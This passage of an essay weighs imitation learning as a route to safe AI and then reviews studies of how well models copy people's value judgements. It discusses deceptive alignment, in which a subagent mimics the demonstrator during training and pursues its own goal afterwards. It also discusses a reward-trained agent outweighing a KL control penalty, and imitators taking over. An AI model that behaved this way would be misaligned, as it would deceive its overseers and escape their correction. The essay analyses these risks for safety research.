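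This measure doesn't distinguish between a robot that always fails to stack the blocks and one that fails 5% of the time, so it isn't much help to the teacher. The teacher wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the person never does.

Training against a distinguisher can go wrong in a similar way. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the machine can't learn to. The distinguisher may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. The machine then spends its time trying to collect stars and scores badly, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. Christiano suggests that the human should notice this and stop collecting stars, so that the distinguisher has to learn a different rule.

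Similarly, Ines's copy can't look in a spaniel's ear. It would come closest to her method by asking the owner to describe the ear, but training on a record of diagnoses makes it more likely to guess.

Cohen responded to *Against mimicry* in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*. He accepted that an imitator with too little data, or a poor method of prediction, could fail as the robot does. But he said a good predictor would learn as much of the person's behavior as it could. He thought that wanting the robot to stack the blocks regardless amounted to wishing for a safe AI that simply solves the task.

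His reply works better for a shortage of data than for a lack of ability, since more demonstrations won't make the robot's arm faster. He is right that a copy doesn't have to be useful to be a copy, but Christiano's objection is also about safety. When a machine can't match the person, its behaviour depends on how it approximates them, so it isn't guaranteed to do only what they would do.

### When one mistake leads to another

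If a driver always keeps to the middle of the road, recordings of their driving don't show how to get back from the edge. A car trained on those recordings may drift slightly into a position the driver was never in, steer worse there and drift further. A conversation can go wrong in the same way. Suppose Ines's copy tells an owner a comforting lie in its third reply. Its fourth reply depends on everything written so far, including the lie, and her records contain no example of what she says after lying. The copy may correct itself, or it may keep answering as a dishonest vet would.

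The copy disagreed with Ines on 5 of 200 familiar questions, or 2.5%. Suppose that it has the same chance of a first mistake at each turn of a conversation, and that after one mistake every later turn is wrong too. In a conversation of H turns with an error rate of ε, the expected number of wrong turns is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big) \le \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

The table compares this with a copy that recovers at once from every mistake.

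| Turns | Wrong turns if the copy recovers at once | Wrong turns if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 15.2 |

When the length doubles from 20 to 40 turns, the first figure doubles but the second more than triples. The standard bound for behavioural cloning likewise grows with the square of the number of steps. According to Foster and colleagues, Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that individual errors can make total loss grow this fast even in a world with only three possible situations.

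Foster and colleagues themselves weaken the result. The older analysis is based on mistakes at each step, whereas they measure how well the copy predicts whole runs, using the log-probability loss. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the bound on Hellinger distance given earlier also limits the chance that the copy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run. With the same figures, but 10,000 whole conversations instead of 10,000 answers, that chance is at most about 0.4%, however long the conversations are. Even if every departure spoiled all 40 turns, the average would be at most about 0.15 wrong turns per conversation. The bound on wrong turns therefore grows in proportion to the conversation's length rather than its square.

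The demonstrator's policy must still be among the candidates, and the copy must use the same rule at every step. If it learns a separate rule for each step, growth with the square of the number of steps returns. That growth is also unavoidable in the worst case for demonstrators who act partly at random, as people do. Foster and colleagues avoid it by assuming something close to "recoverability", which means that one wrong step does little harm if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. A vet's tactless remark to an owner would usually fit this assumption, but putting down the wrong dog would not.

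In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's shortfall, scaled for the length of the run, didn't grow as the runs got longer. Language generation gave broadly similar but more complicated results.

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) study copies that can't represent the demonstrator's policy, as often happens when a small model learns from a large one. They say cloning tends to accumulate errors and stop improving in such cases, even with plenty of data. In their method, the copy acts and the demonstrator says what they would have done at points along its path. The copy only needs to be able to represent how well each action would turn out if the demonstrator took over, not which of several equally good actions the demonstrator would choose. In simulated control tasks, this method did better than cloning and two other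 methods, especially when the copy's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's. They also prove that recorded demonstrations alone can't provide this advantage without stronger assumptions.

The method has two drawbacks for copying Ines. A copy may serve an owner as well as she does without sharing her judgements, because two equally useful answers may express different verdicts. The researcher would also have to show Ines conversations in which the copy had already lied and ask what she would write next. She might find that hard to answer, because she wouldn't have lied in the first place.

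A single short answer has no earlier mistakes to build on, so 195 out of 200 is a fair estimate of the copy's accuracy on questions of the same kind. Its mistake about the nurse and the man with dementia came from an unfamiliar question, not from accumulated error. A long answer falls between a short answer and a long conversation, because the model writes it token by token and the rest of the answer usually supports whatever verdict comes first. For long conversations, the 97.5% may be far too high, and finding out by how much would require testing whole conversations.

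### Planning without human limits

Accumulated mistakes usually make a copy less competent than the person, but David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) describes a copy that is inaccurate because it plans too well. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn to imitate them by planning as well. But it probably won't learn exactly the process people use. It might leave out a limit on how far ahead they look, or on how much of something they want. A planner without such limits could have reasons to acquire power and resources whatever its goal.

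Suppose Ines raises money for an animal shelter. She would stop once the shelter could feed all its animals, but it has never had that much money. Her records therefore fit both a planner that stops when the shelter has enough and a planner that never stops. The second is simpler to describe because it doesn't need a figure for how much is enough. The two would behave differently only if the shelter had enough money, for example after a large bequest.

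Krueger acknowledges that a copy's mistakes might be fairly harmless, and that developers might be able to exclude models that plan. He says he is very uncertain how much the problem matters.

In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen replied that a predictor would soon reject the idea that a person is a dangerously powerful planner, because such a planner would try to take over the world and the people in the training data don't. The predictor might still be slightly wrong about people's goals, but it would predict that they pursue those goals as people do. Krueger called this a very good argument, but he was imagining a neural network rather than an ideal predictor. A network often learns a general idea first and its exceptions later. It might learn to plan before it learned people's restrictions and rules of thumb, and be dangerous in the meantime.

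Cohen and Hutter return to the argument in their 2025 paper and think it relies on two different ideas of competence. The sensible, goal-directed behaviour in human records looks competent, but it is nothing like seizing control of humanity to guarantee success. A predictor also has to account for all its data, and a model in which people plan with ordinary human ability in most situations but perfectly in a few would be needlessly complicated. They expect an advanced learning algorithm to make any small change to its model that would fit the data better.

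Their reply assumes that the data contain evidence of the limits and that training continues long enough to use it. The first assumption is reasonable for a model trained on a lot of human text, because people in such text constantly go home at five or decide that something is good enough. It is weaker for a narrow set of records like those from the shelter, which never show Ines stopping. In plain imitation, Krueger's dangerous period also requires someone to use the half-trained network before it has learned the restrictions, because training only compares its predictions with a record and so gives it little chance to do harm.

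### Predictors and imitators

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting what a person will write can be harder than writing it. He supposes that a list somewhere on the internet gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Its writer could pick 53 and 59 and multiply them. A model that has just read "3,127" has to find the factors, which is harder, and for very large primes no practical method exists. Similarly, a scientist reports results after running an experiment, but the model has to predict them from the preceding text. Training can therefore keep rewarding better prediction well beyond human ability.

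Yudkowsky compares a model trained to predict people's text to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess their mistakes and act them out, without being equally prone to error herself. He concludes that predicting people's text is different from being a person, and harder, so it would be surprising if the model thought as people do. If he is right, a copy could match Ines on ordinary questions by a method unlike hers, and the two methods might give different answers in unfamiliar situations.

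Reviewers of the post on LessWrong agreed that the training task doesn't stop at human ability, but some disputed what follows from this. One pointed out that the post's title makes a claim about the models, while its argument supports a claim about the task. Another discussion was about the lowest possible loss, which reveals little about what a particular system will achieve, because that depends on the system's design and limits. For example, a model that can't factor large numbers will do badly at predicting text that contains those factors.

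For ordinary text, following a person's reasoning may be one of the most efficient ways to predict their conclusion. If Ines explains that an owner has a decision to make and then gives her verdict, a model can use the same reasoning to predict that verdict. The difficulty of the task doesn't show whether the copy's method resembles hers. One reviewer thought the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because developers were training models in many ways besides predicting human text.

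Cohen and Hutter respond to two related arguments by Yudkowsky. One argument is that a model that can simulate a person working out how to achieve something must itself contain that ability, and that this part of the model will compute that controlling humanity is the best way to achieve its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine only produces a plan. To predict an email in which Ines orders bandages, the model may calculate how to get bandages, but it uses the result to predict her words, and nothing in that process would lead it to carry out the plan.

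The other argument is that good prediction can require deciding what to pay attention to. A part of the model that makes those decisions has accurate prediction as its goal, and might pursue it by taking control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part has only ever affected the calculation it belongs to, so the simplest account of what its choices do doesn't include the outside world.

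Both replies assume that training does nothing with the model's output except compare it with the record. That is true of behavioural cloning, but not of training in which developers have a model send emails or run programs and let it see the results, because its outputs then have effects outside the training calculation.

Gwern Branwen suggested another route, in which an imitator mistakes its own recent behaviour for the start of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator would write what a human author would write, and that no human author knows a plan that would work. This is a good answer about world domination, but smaller harms don't require special knowledge. A copy of Ines that continued a conversation as if it were a story about a corrupt vet could still lie to an owner.

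### Copies that behave well only in training

A copy might also match Ines throughout training because doing so serves another goal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility, called deceptive alignment, in 2019, and Cohen and Hutter restate it for imitation. Part of the network, the "subagent", develops its own goal. It has learned that it is part of a program in training and that the trainer will adjust the network whenever its answers differ from Ines's. To protect its goal, it answers as she would until training ends, then pursues the goal. The network has the same loss as an honest copy that gives the recorded answers the same probabilities.

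Cohen and Hutter object that the 2019 paper's examples are about agents trained by reward, not imitators. They also question whether the subagent would have the necessary beliefs. It would need to believe that it is part of a program running on a computer on Earth and that it will still exist after the next adjustment, but neither belief helps it predict what Ines will say.

Cohen and Hutter also argue that training would gradually remove the subagent. The network must contain another part, the "subimitator", that works out what Ines would say. During training, the subagent can do nothing more useful than approve the subimitator's answer every time, and they say "a rock could do that." Training should therefore put the subagent's parameters to better use. The subagent can't prevent this through its choice of outputs, because only one choice is acceptable. Similarly, they say, a network trained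 to identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists behind pieces of music would gradually lose the second skill if the trainers stopped using music. They admit that their argument isn't conclusive and depends partly on the network's design.

The objection about beliefs is weakest for copies built on language models. A system trained only on pictures and keystrokes has little basis for representing its own training, but a language model's training data probably includes descriptions of how developers train language models. Cohen and Hutter distinguish between knowledge of how the world works and knowledge of how one's own outputs affect it. Imitation doesn't directly teach the second, but a model trained on those descriptions needs only to recognise that they apply to it.

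The argument about wearing away depends on training reusing parameters that contribute nothing. But large networks may have spare capacity, and training makes only small adjustments once a copy predicts almost as well as it can. The argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that imitation would create a subagent than to expect it to remove an existing one, such as one formed during earlier training by reward.

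Cohen and Hutter also reply to Christiano, who imagined a predictor that seriously considers whether intelligent beings elsewhere planted its data to influence our world through well-timed errors. They answer that any such explanation has a simpler version without the beings. The dispute mainly concerns an ideal predictor that weighs every explanation by its simplicity. It matters less for networks, because their training never compares all possible explanations.

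These rebuttals don't cover a system that uses a copy only to restrain an agent trained by reward. Suppose developers penalise the agent according to its KL divergence from a model of Ines. If the agent took an action she would never take, a penalty based on her real probabilities would be infinite. But in an unfamiliar situation the model may be uncertain and give that action a probability of one in a thousand. If the agent always takes it, the penalty is then only ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, which a large enough reward could outweigh. Cohen and colleagues conclude in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a penalty doesn't reliably control an advanced agent, even when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of someone trustworthy. Their alternative uses an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, although Cohen, Hutter and colleagues can't yet make it practical without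 approximations.

### How accurately a copy must model values

In an exchange with Cohen under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Wei Dai argued that a safe imitator would need an accurate model of human values, while a dangerous agent trained by reward might need to know only that people's values differed from its own and that they would probably resist it. Such an agent could also choose which features of people to model in detail, whereas an imitator would have to reproduce even irrelevant quirks, such as the memories that a particular picture brings back. Wei Dai therefore expected dangerous agents to arrive before safe imitators, and noted that agents trained by reward had reached human level in multiplayer video games first.

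Cohen replied that an imitator only has to predict people in the situations they will actually face. An agent trying to control the world has to model much more of it, including how clever people would respond to plans it might never carry out. He thought games were a misleading comparison, because an agent that plays against copies of itself already has a model of its opponents. Wei Dai wasn't convinced that killing everyone would require a good understanding of human strategy.

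Cohen tolerated moderate errors about values partly because people pursue goals lazily and indifference to human life is extreme. Cohen also argued that operators could reward the imitators for their work, and that if the work was manageable and everyone was fairly content, an imitator would have to be very unlike a person to organise a rebellion.

The other was that an imitator wouldn't know about its own errors. To understand how its values differed from real people's, it would need a more accurate model of people than the one it was using, and using that model would improve its predictions. This may well prevent an imitator from deliberately exploiting the difference, but mistakes can do harm without anyone knowing about them. If the nurse follows the advice of Ines's copy, the man with dementia still learns every morning that his wife is dead, even though the copy doesn't know its advice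 is wrong.

Wei Dai also asked about situations that the training data wouldn't include. If someone asked an imitation about a childhood missing from its records, it might have to invent memories, then later realise they were false and panic, as a person might. An imitation that managed other imitations would probably suspect that it was one too, a position no human demonstrator has been in. Cohen admitted that he didn't know how some of this would work. But his learner was supposed to call in real people when something was unfamiliar, so he thought the question was what those people would do, and he trusted well-adjusted people not to kill everyone.

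That answer depends on the learner's ability to recognise what is unfamiliar. Wei Dai also pointed out that if the learner chose one of its candidate models at random for each reply, it might say that the weather was good and then that it was bad. Cohen suggested keeping the same candidate until a person next stepped in, which would solve most of the problem. Without that change, a copy of Ines could be strict about lying in one reply and lenient in the next, even if each candidate was consistent.

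Cohen's reasons are more convincing when the imitators do work much like the work in their training data. But he proposes having them police the world, which is very different work and would give them great power. Wei Dai's demand for accuracy is strongest when the work is unfamiliar and the imitators have that much power.

### Whether safety requires a close copy

Cohen and Wei Dai disagreed about how accurate a copy of human values has to be. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith asks whether a safe AI needs motives like ours at all. He is responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AIs with a complicated mix of strange drives, and that such an AI, if sufficiently powerful, will take over and create a world that people would consider worthless.

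Carlsmith isn't sure that the drives will be so strange. Models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, which makes their motives more likely to involve those concepts. But he thinks strange drives are plausible and considers what would follow from them.

He accepts that an AI with unlimited power over the future would need values that were almost exactly right, because pursuing slightly wrong values to an extreme could destroy nearly everything people care about. But developers don't have to build such an AI. He would prefer one that follows instructions safely and whose most important motives are objections to certain kinds of action, not preferences about the distant future. An AI that objects to lying would refuse to lie now even if that meant telling five lies later, because it checks whether its next action is a lie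 instead of trying to minimise the number of lies in the world.

In Carlsmith's account, an AI's decision about whether to seize power depends on how much it wants power, how satisfied it is with its permitted options, how strongly it objects to the forbidden ones, and how much it fears the consequences of failure. Developers can also limit what it is able to do. An AI with odd motives and some ambition could still decline to seize power if its objections and the risk of failure outweighed the attraction.

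He compares this with image recognition, where a classifier may misidentify specially altered pictures that no person would, yet be reliable enough for its real job. Similarly, an AI with strange motives has to behave safely in the dangerous situations it actually encounters, not in every imaginable one.

By this standard, a copy of Ines could be safe while getting some of her values wrong. It might make the mistake about the nurse and still refuse to deceive its operators or to resist shutdown. But a perfect copy might not be safe. Carlsmith thinks even an AI with exactly the right long-term values would have reasons to take over, since it could use the power to bring about what it valued.

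His proposal has its own difficulties. An AI that works hard towards a distant goal may find a harmful method that its objections don't quite cover. If developers teach it not to lie, for instance, it may look for a way to gain power without lying. Carlsmith calls this the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor", and it is worse when an AI has many possible routes to power. He also concedes that the less human an AI's motives are, the harder it is to predict how they will apply in a new case. If AIs are smarter than people and have strange drives, he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on them to turn down opportunities for power. If developers have to do so at first, he wants them to stop as soon as they can.

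## How well trained copies reproduce people's value judgements

Researchers have trained models to imitate a crowd's moral verdicts, a philosopher's prose and the survey answers of thousands of people, then measured how closely the models matched the originals. An agreement rate means little without a baseline, because a model can match a person more than half the time just by giving the most common answer to each question.

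Most of the larger studies also used prompting rather than training. The researchers put a person's earlier answers into the prompt of an ordinary language model and told it to answer as that person. They therefore measured how well a model can imitate someone from answers in its prompt, which may differ from what behavioural cloning would achieve with the same answers.

### Delphi and the majority verdict

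*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang et al., 2021) describes Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Crowd workers, hired online for small tasks, had made these judgements for earlier datasets on social norms, ethics and prejudice. When a user types in a situation, Delphi returns a category and a short written verdict. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that Delphi rates running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. Nearly everyone would agree, so this verdict is little evidence of whose values Delphi has copied.

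Talat and colleagues raise that question in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). The Delphi team asked three workers whether each written verdict was plausible and took the majority's opinion as correct. Suppose 40% of workers would let a vet put down a healthy dog at its owner's request. The chance that at least two of three workers hold this view is

$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352$$

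so the minority shrinks from 40% to about 35%. A view held by 10% of workers wins only 2.8% of the votes. A model trained on the winning answers would learn that people agree more than they do, whereas one trained on every worker's answer could learn the real split.

Talat and colleagues also point out that the Delphi team did not report the workers' demographics, and that the judgements mostly reflect English-speaking culture in the United States. Agreement with such judgements shows only that a model has learned what one group of people tends to approve of.

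A copy that agrees with people on one wording of a question may disagree with them on another. People's verdicts can change with the wording, and a faithful copy should change its verdict in the same cases. To test this, researchers would have to put each wording to both the people and the copy.

### Picking out the real philosopher

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, on subjects such as free will, robots and animal suffering. They collected four answers to each question from the model, without discarding bad ones, and asked 425 people to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

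The 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. If an expert recognises the real answer with probability k and otherwise guesses, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{5} = 0.51$$

and k is about 0.39. On this simple model, the experts recognised Dennett in about two cases out of five. For two of the ten questions, they chose one of the machine's answers more often than his own.

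This result is impressive for a model of that age, but it is better evidence about style than about views. The participants compared whole answers, so they could mistake a machine answer for Dennett's because it sounded like him, even if it stated a position he rejected. An expert could reject an answer for a clumsy phrase even if Dennett would have agreed with every claim in it. A test of views would compare only the positions, or ask Dennett which of the machine's answers he would endorse.

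He had also published on many of these subjects, so the model could often reproduce a verdict from its training data without having to extend it to a new case.

### A thousand people and their answers

Multiple-choice answers don't show a person's style. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, completed a personality questionnaire, played five games for money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

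The researchers first built the copies with GPT-4o. In the latest version of the study, they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and gave it different amounts of information about each person. A *demographic* copy received only the person's age, sex, race and politics. Other copies received the interview, the person's answers to other survey questions, or both. Before scoring the copies, they removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions. Including them would have raised the interview copy's accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4%.

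| Source of the answer | Agreement with the person | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35.0% | 0.44 |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographic copy | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Survey copy | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview copy | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Copy with interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

The people themselves gave the same answer only 79.5% of the time when they repeated the survey. It seems unfair to expect a copy to match someone more closely than that person does, so Park and colleagues had planned to divide each copy's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

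$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{copy's accuracy}}{\text{person's consistency}} = \frac{72.8}{79.5} \approx 0.92$$

The first version of the study became known for a figure of this kind, 85%. Such numbers sound close to perfect, but a program that ignored the individual and always gave the sample's most common answer would score 0.75. A more informative calculation asks how much of the distance between that program and the person's own consistency the copy covers. For the best of these copies, this is

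$$\frac{72.8-59.3}{79.5-59.3} = \frac{13.5}{20.2} \approx 0.67$$

or about two-thirds.

### Why a person's consistency isn't a ceiling

The correction has another weakness, which Ines's wavering about putting down healthy dogs can illustrate. She says yes seven times in ten, so if her answers are independent, two of them agree with probability

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

If a person says yes to a question with probability 0.7 each time she is asked, her own answers agree with each other 58% of the time. Normalised accuracy divides a copy's agreement with her by that figure. A copy that also says yes with probability 0.7 agrees with her 58% of the time and scores 1.00. A copy that always says yes agrees with her 70% of the time and scores about 1.21, although it misses her uncertainty. A copy can therefore score higher by being more decided than the person.

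When the researchers reran the Opus interview copies, the copies gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with 80% for participants. A language model that picks one likely answer every time can score well without reproducing anyone's uncertainty.

Memory has the opposite effect on the correction. If participants remembered some of their first answers, their consistency would look higher than it was, and the copies' normalised scores would be too low. Park and colleagues suspect this happened to some extent, because for 108 of 131 questions their two-week retest correlations were higher than the reliability that earlier researchers had estimated from interviews two years apart.

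For questions with ordered options, the researchers also corrected the correlation between copies and people by Spearman's method. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The observed correlation for the best copies was 0.64 and the participants' retest correlation was 0.76. If a copy were perfectly steady, the corrected figure would be

$$\frac{0.64}{\sqrt{0.76 \times 1}} \approx 0.73$$

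After allowing for slight variation in the copies' answers, Park and colleagues report 0.74. The correction matters more for some values than for others. Participants' answers about suicide and about sex and abortion were very stable, with retest correlations of about 0.90. Their answers about race and immigration were less stable, averaging 0.70, which limits how well a copy can reproduce them.

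### Moral attitudes and facts

The overall figures mix questions about values with questions such as whether someone has a supervisor at work. Park and colleagues also report each group of questions separately, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement and a copy matches the person's answers 70% of the time, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.40.

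| Type of question | Person two weeks later | Interview and survey | Interview | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and moral attitudes | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Political attitudes and votes | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Descriptions of oneself | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Facts and behaviour | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

People were about as consistent on moral questions as on factual ones, but the copies were worse at the moral questions. The interview copy's kappa was 73% of the person's own on facts and behaviour and 44% on moral attitudes. Adding the survey answers raised these figures to 78% and 65%. The gap looks smaller in raw accuracy. The best copy agreed with people on 69% of the moral questions and 81% of the factual ones, while people agreed with themselves on 79% and 85%.

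Imitation transferred some value judgements, but less completely than facts about the same people. The interviews help explain the difference. In a separate run, the model searched the transcripts of a sample of 200 participants for answers to the survey questions. It found that 70% of the answers about facts and behaviour were stated or clearly implied, compared with only 24% of those about moral attitudes, and just 1% of moral attitudes were stated outright. The copy therefore usually had to infer a person's moral attitudes from other things they had said. For example, one participant claimed to be very liberal "in almost all situations", and the model used this to predict their view on the death penalty.

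Survey answers gave the copies much more direct help with values. For example, when predicting someone's view of sex before marriage, the survey copy had access to that person's answer to the same question about people in their early teens. A good prediction in such a case shows that one attitude predicts a closely related one, but not that the copy could extend the person's values to an unfamiliar problem.

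The researchers also trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method with no understanding of language, to predict participants' answers. The training data were participants' demographics and survey answers, including other participants' answers to the question being predicted. The trees reached 72.6% accuracy, about the same as the best prompted copy. Nobody would say that decision trees hold anyone's values, so this level of accuracy can't be evidence that a language model does.

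Copies' opinions also followed ideology more closely than people's own opinions did. Across 92 political and social questions, the average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among participants, 0.38 among the best prompted copies and 0.57 among the demographic copies. One Republican participant agreed with his party about immigration but supported abortion rights and legal marijuana. A copy that relies too much on party is likely to miss the views that set him apart from other Republicans.

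The copies similarly exaggerated effects in the five experiments. The best prompted copies overstated them by a median factor of 4.9, and demographic copies by 8.2. In one experiment, participants read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medicines, either on purpose or by accident, and researchers recorded whether they then chose a task about blame and punishment. In another, participants said whether they would harm a stranger for money after reading either a bare reference to "a man" or a description of him as an individual. The description had no clear effect on the real participants or on copies built from interviews, but it made demographic copies less willing to harm him and survey copies more willing.

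### Sharing five dollars

Choices in the games were much harder to predict than survey answers. In the dictator game, a participant divided $5 with a stranger, who had no say. The other games involved trusting a partner with money, returning some of it, contributing to a shared pot, and choosing whether to cooperate. Participants knew that one game would determine a real bonus.

Park and colleagues scaled every choice from 0 to 1 and measured the average error. The copy with both the interview and the survey had an error of 0.29, slightly worse than the demographic copy's 0.27 and no better than the 0.28 from predicting the sample's average for everybody. On the scale of the dictator game, 0.29 is $1.45. When the participants chose again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21, or $1.05.

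Two hours of conversation about someone's life didn't help the copy predict what they would do with a few dollars, and may even have made its predictions worse. The correlation between a person's choices and the copy's was 0.45 for the best-informed copy and 0.56 for the demographic one. When participants were retested, their two sets of choices had a correlation of 0.90. People's choices were therefore stable enough to predict, but the copies lacked the information they needed or used it badly.

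No participant had said in the interview how they would play, and the model found a basis for inferring a choice in only 5.5% of cases. It also chose the option that earned the most money more often than people did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

The games are an imperfect test of values. Someone who keeps their money in the trust game may be selfish, or may expect their partner to give nothing back. The dictator game avoids that problem because the other person can't respond, but how someone divides a few dollars in a research study may not show how generous they are with friends.

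### Twins that resemble their demographic group

Whether a copy has captured a person's values depends partly on whether it distinguishes that person from similar people. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this with "digital twins", which are language models given detailed information about real individuals. Toubia, Peng and others had earlier created Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. Twins built from it had predicted 72% of held-back answers, or 88% after correcting for people's inconsistency, but the team hadn't compared them with copies given only a person's demographics.

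The later project made this comparison in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or attitudes to hiring by algorithm. The participants included 1,784 people from the original dataset. The twins had to predict responses to material that often had little to do with the original questions. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 0.833. They also measured the correlation between people's scores and their twins' scores on each outcome, which shows whether people who score higher than others tend to have twins that do too.

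| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers, including demographics | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Once the model had people's demographics, adding hundreds of extra answers made no significant difference to accuracy. The extra answers did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to only about 4% of the variation between people. Twins can put people in the right order without getting closer to their actual answers. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4. Twins based only on demographics both answer 3. Twins based on the extra answers as well give 3 and 5, which is the right order, but each is still one point off.

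The twins' answers were also closer to those of demographic copies (an average distance of 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they imitated (0.252). In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's. So in this study, the twins mostly predicted the group's answers, with a small adjustment for the individual.

Several of the errors concerned values. Correlations were lower on political outcomes and on outcomes where one answer was more socially acceptable. Twins were more likely than their originals to believe that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's health care. But they did relatively well on some social outcomes, including those about conflict and helping others, so values weren't always harder to predict.

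Using other models didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset, and Centaur, the model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. The highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 set to give less random answers.

Park and colleagues found more individuality in copies given both a person's interview and survey. These copies agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a copy given no information about the person 64% of the time. Their demographic copies behaved as Peng and colleagues would expect, agreeing with the person only 61% of the time and with the uninformed copy 75%. The interview and survey also helped a fine-tuned open model. Trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, it reached 75.2% with each person's interview and survey, but only 62.2% with demographics alone.

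The two results can both be true because the tests were different. Park and colleagues mostly predicted answers to a survey from other answers to the same survey, or from an interview that covered much of the same ground. Peng and colleagues invited people back for new studies on subjects from luxury goods to storytelling. Peng and colleagues also correlated answers across people for each question, while Park and colleagues usually correlated them across questions for each person, which raises a copy's score for predicting preferences that almost everybody shares. The models differed too, as Opus 5.5 is newer than GPT-4.1. The comparison suggests that a copy reflects the individual when it has information closely related to the question, and otherwise reflects the group.

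Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, reached a similar headline figure using existing survey data. They built copies of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. They tested three open models with different amounts of information, two ways of representing it and two reasoning settings. The best of the 60 combinations reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.59 on 183 held-back questions. Choosing the best combination after the fact may overstate the method's accuracy. The figures also combine all the questions, so they don't show how well the copies did on value judgements.

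### Predicting what a patient would choose

Suppose Ines is unconscious after a stroke and her doctors must decide whether to continue the treatment keeping her alive. In many countries, whoever decides for her is supposed to choose as she would have chosen, a principle called *substituted judgement*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the question of what the patient would have decided from the ethical claim that others should act accordingly. Relatives often misjudge what the patient would have decided, and some are distressed at having to decide alone.

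In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model to estimate what treatment a particular patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that the model would use large surveys to learn how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age, religion and education. Critics objected that a decision about someone like Ines should reflect her own values, not the average preferences of similar people. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on material from the individual patient, which could include their writing.

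That would give the predictor access to Ines's values, but it might not use them. If she had written that she never wanted to depend on a machine, the model might rely on that statement, or on her age and churchgoing. Peng and colleagues gave their twins hundreds of personal answers, and the twins still mostly resembled demographic copies. The model that inferred someone's view on the death penalty from the word "liberal" was also using a group tendency, although it found the word in a personal interview. A model can therefore predict Ines's choice correctly without using the reasons she would have had for it.

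*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a 2026 critique, applies the objection about autonomy to predictions from group data and proposes a different AI tool. Another objection would remain even if the predictor used exactly Ines's reasons. She has the authority to refuse treatment because it is her life, and she hasn't given that authority to a model that predicts her refusal. A signed refusal would record a decision she had made, while the model's prediction is only evidence of what she might have decided.

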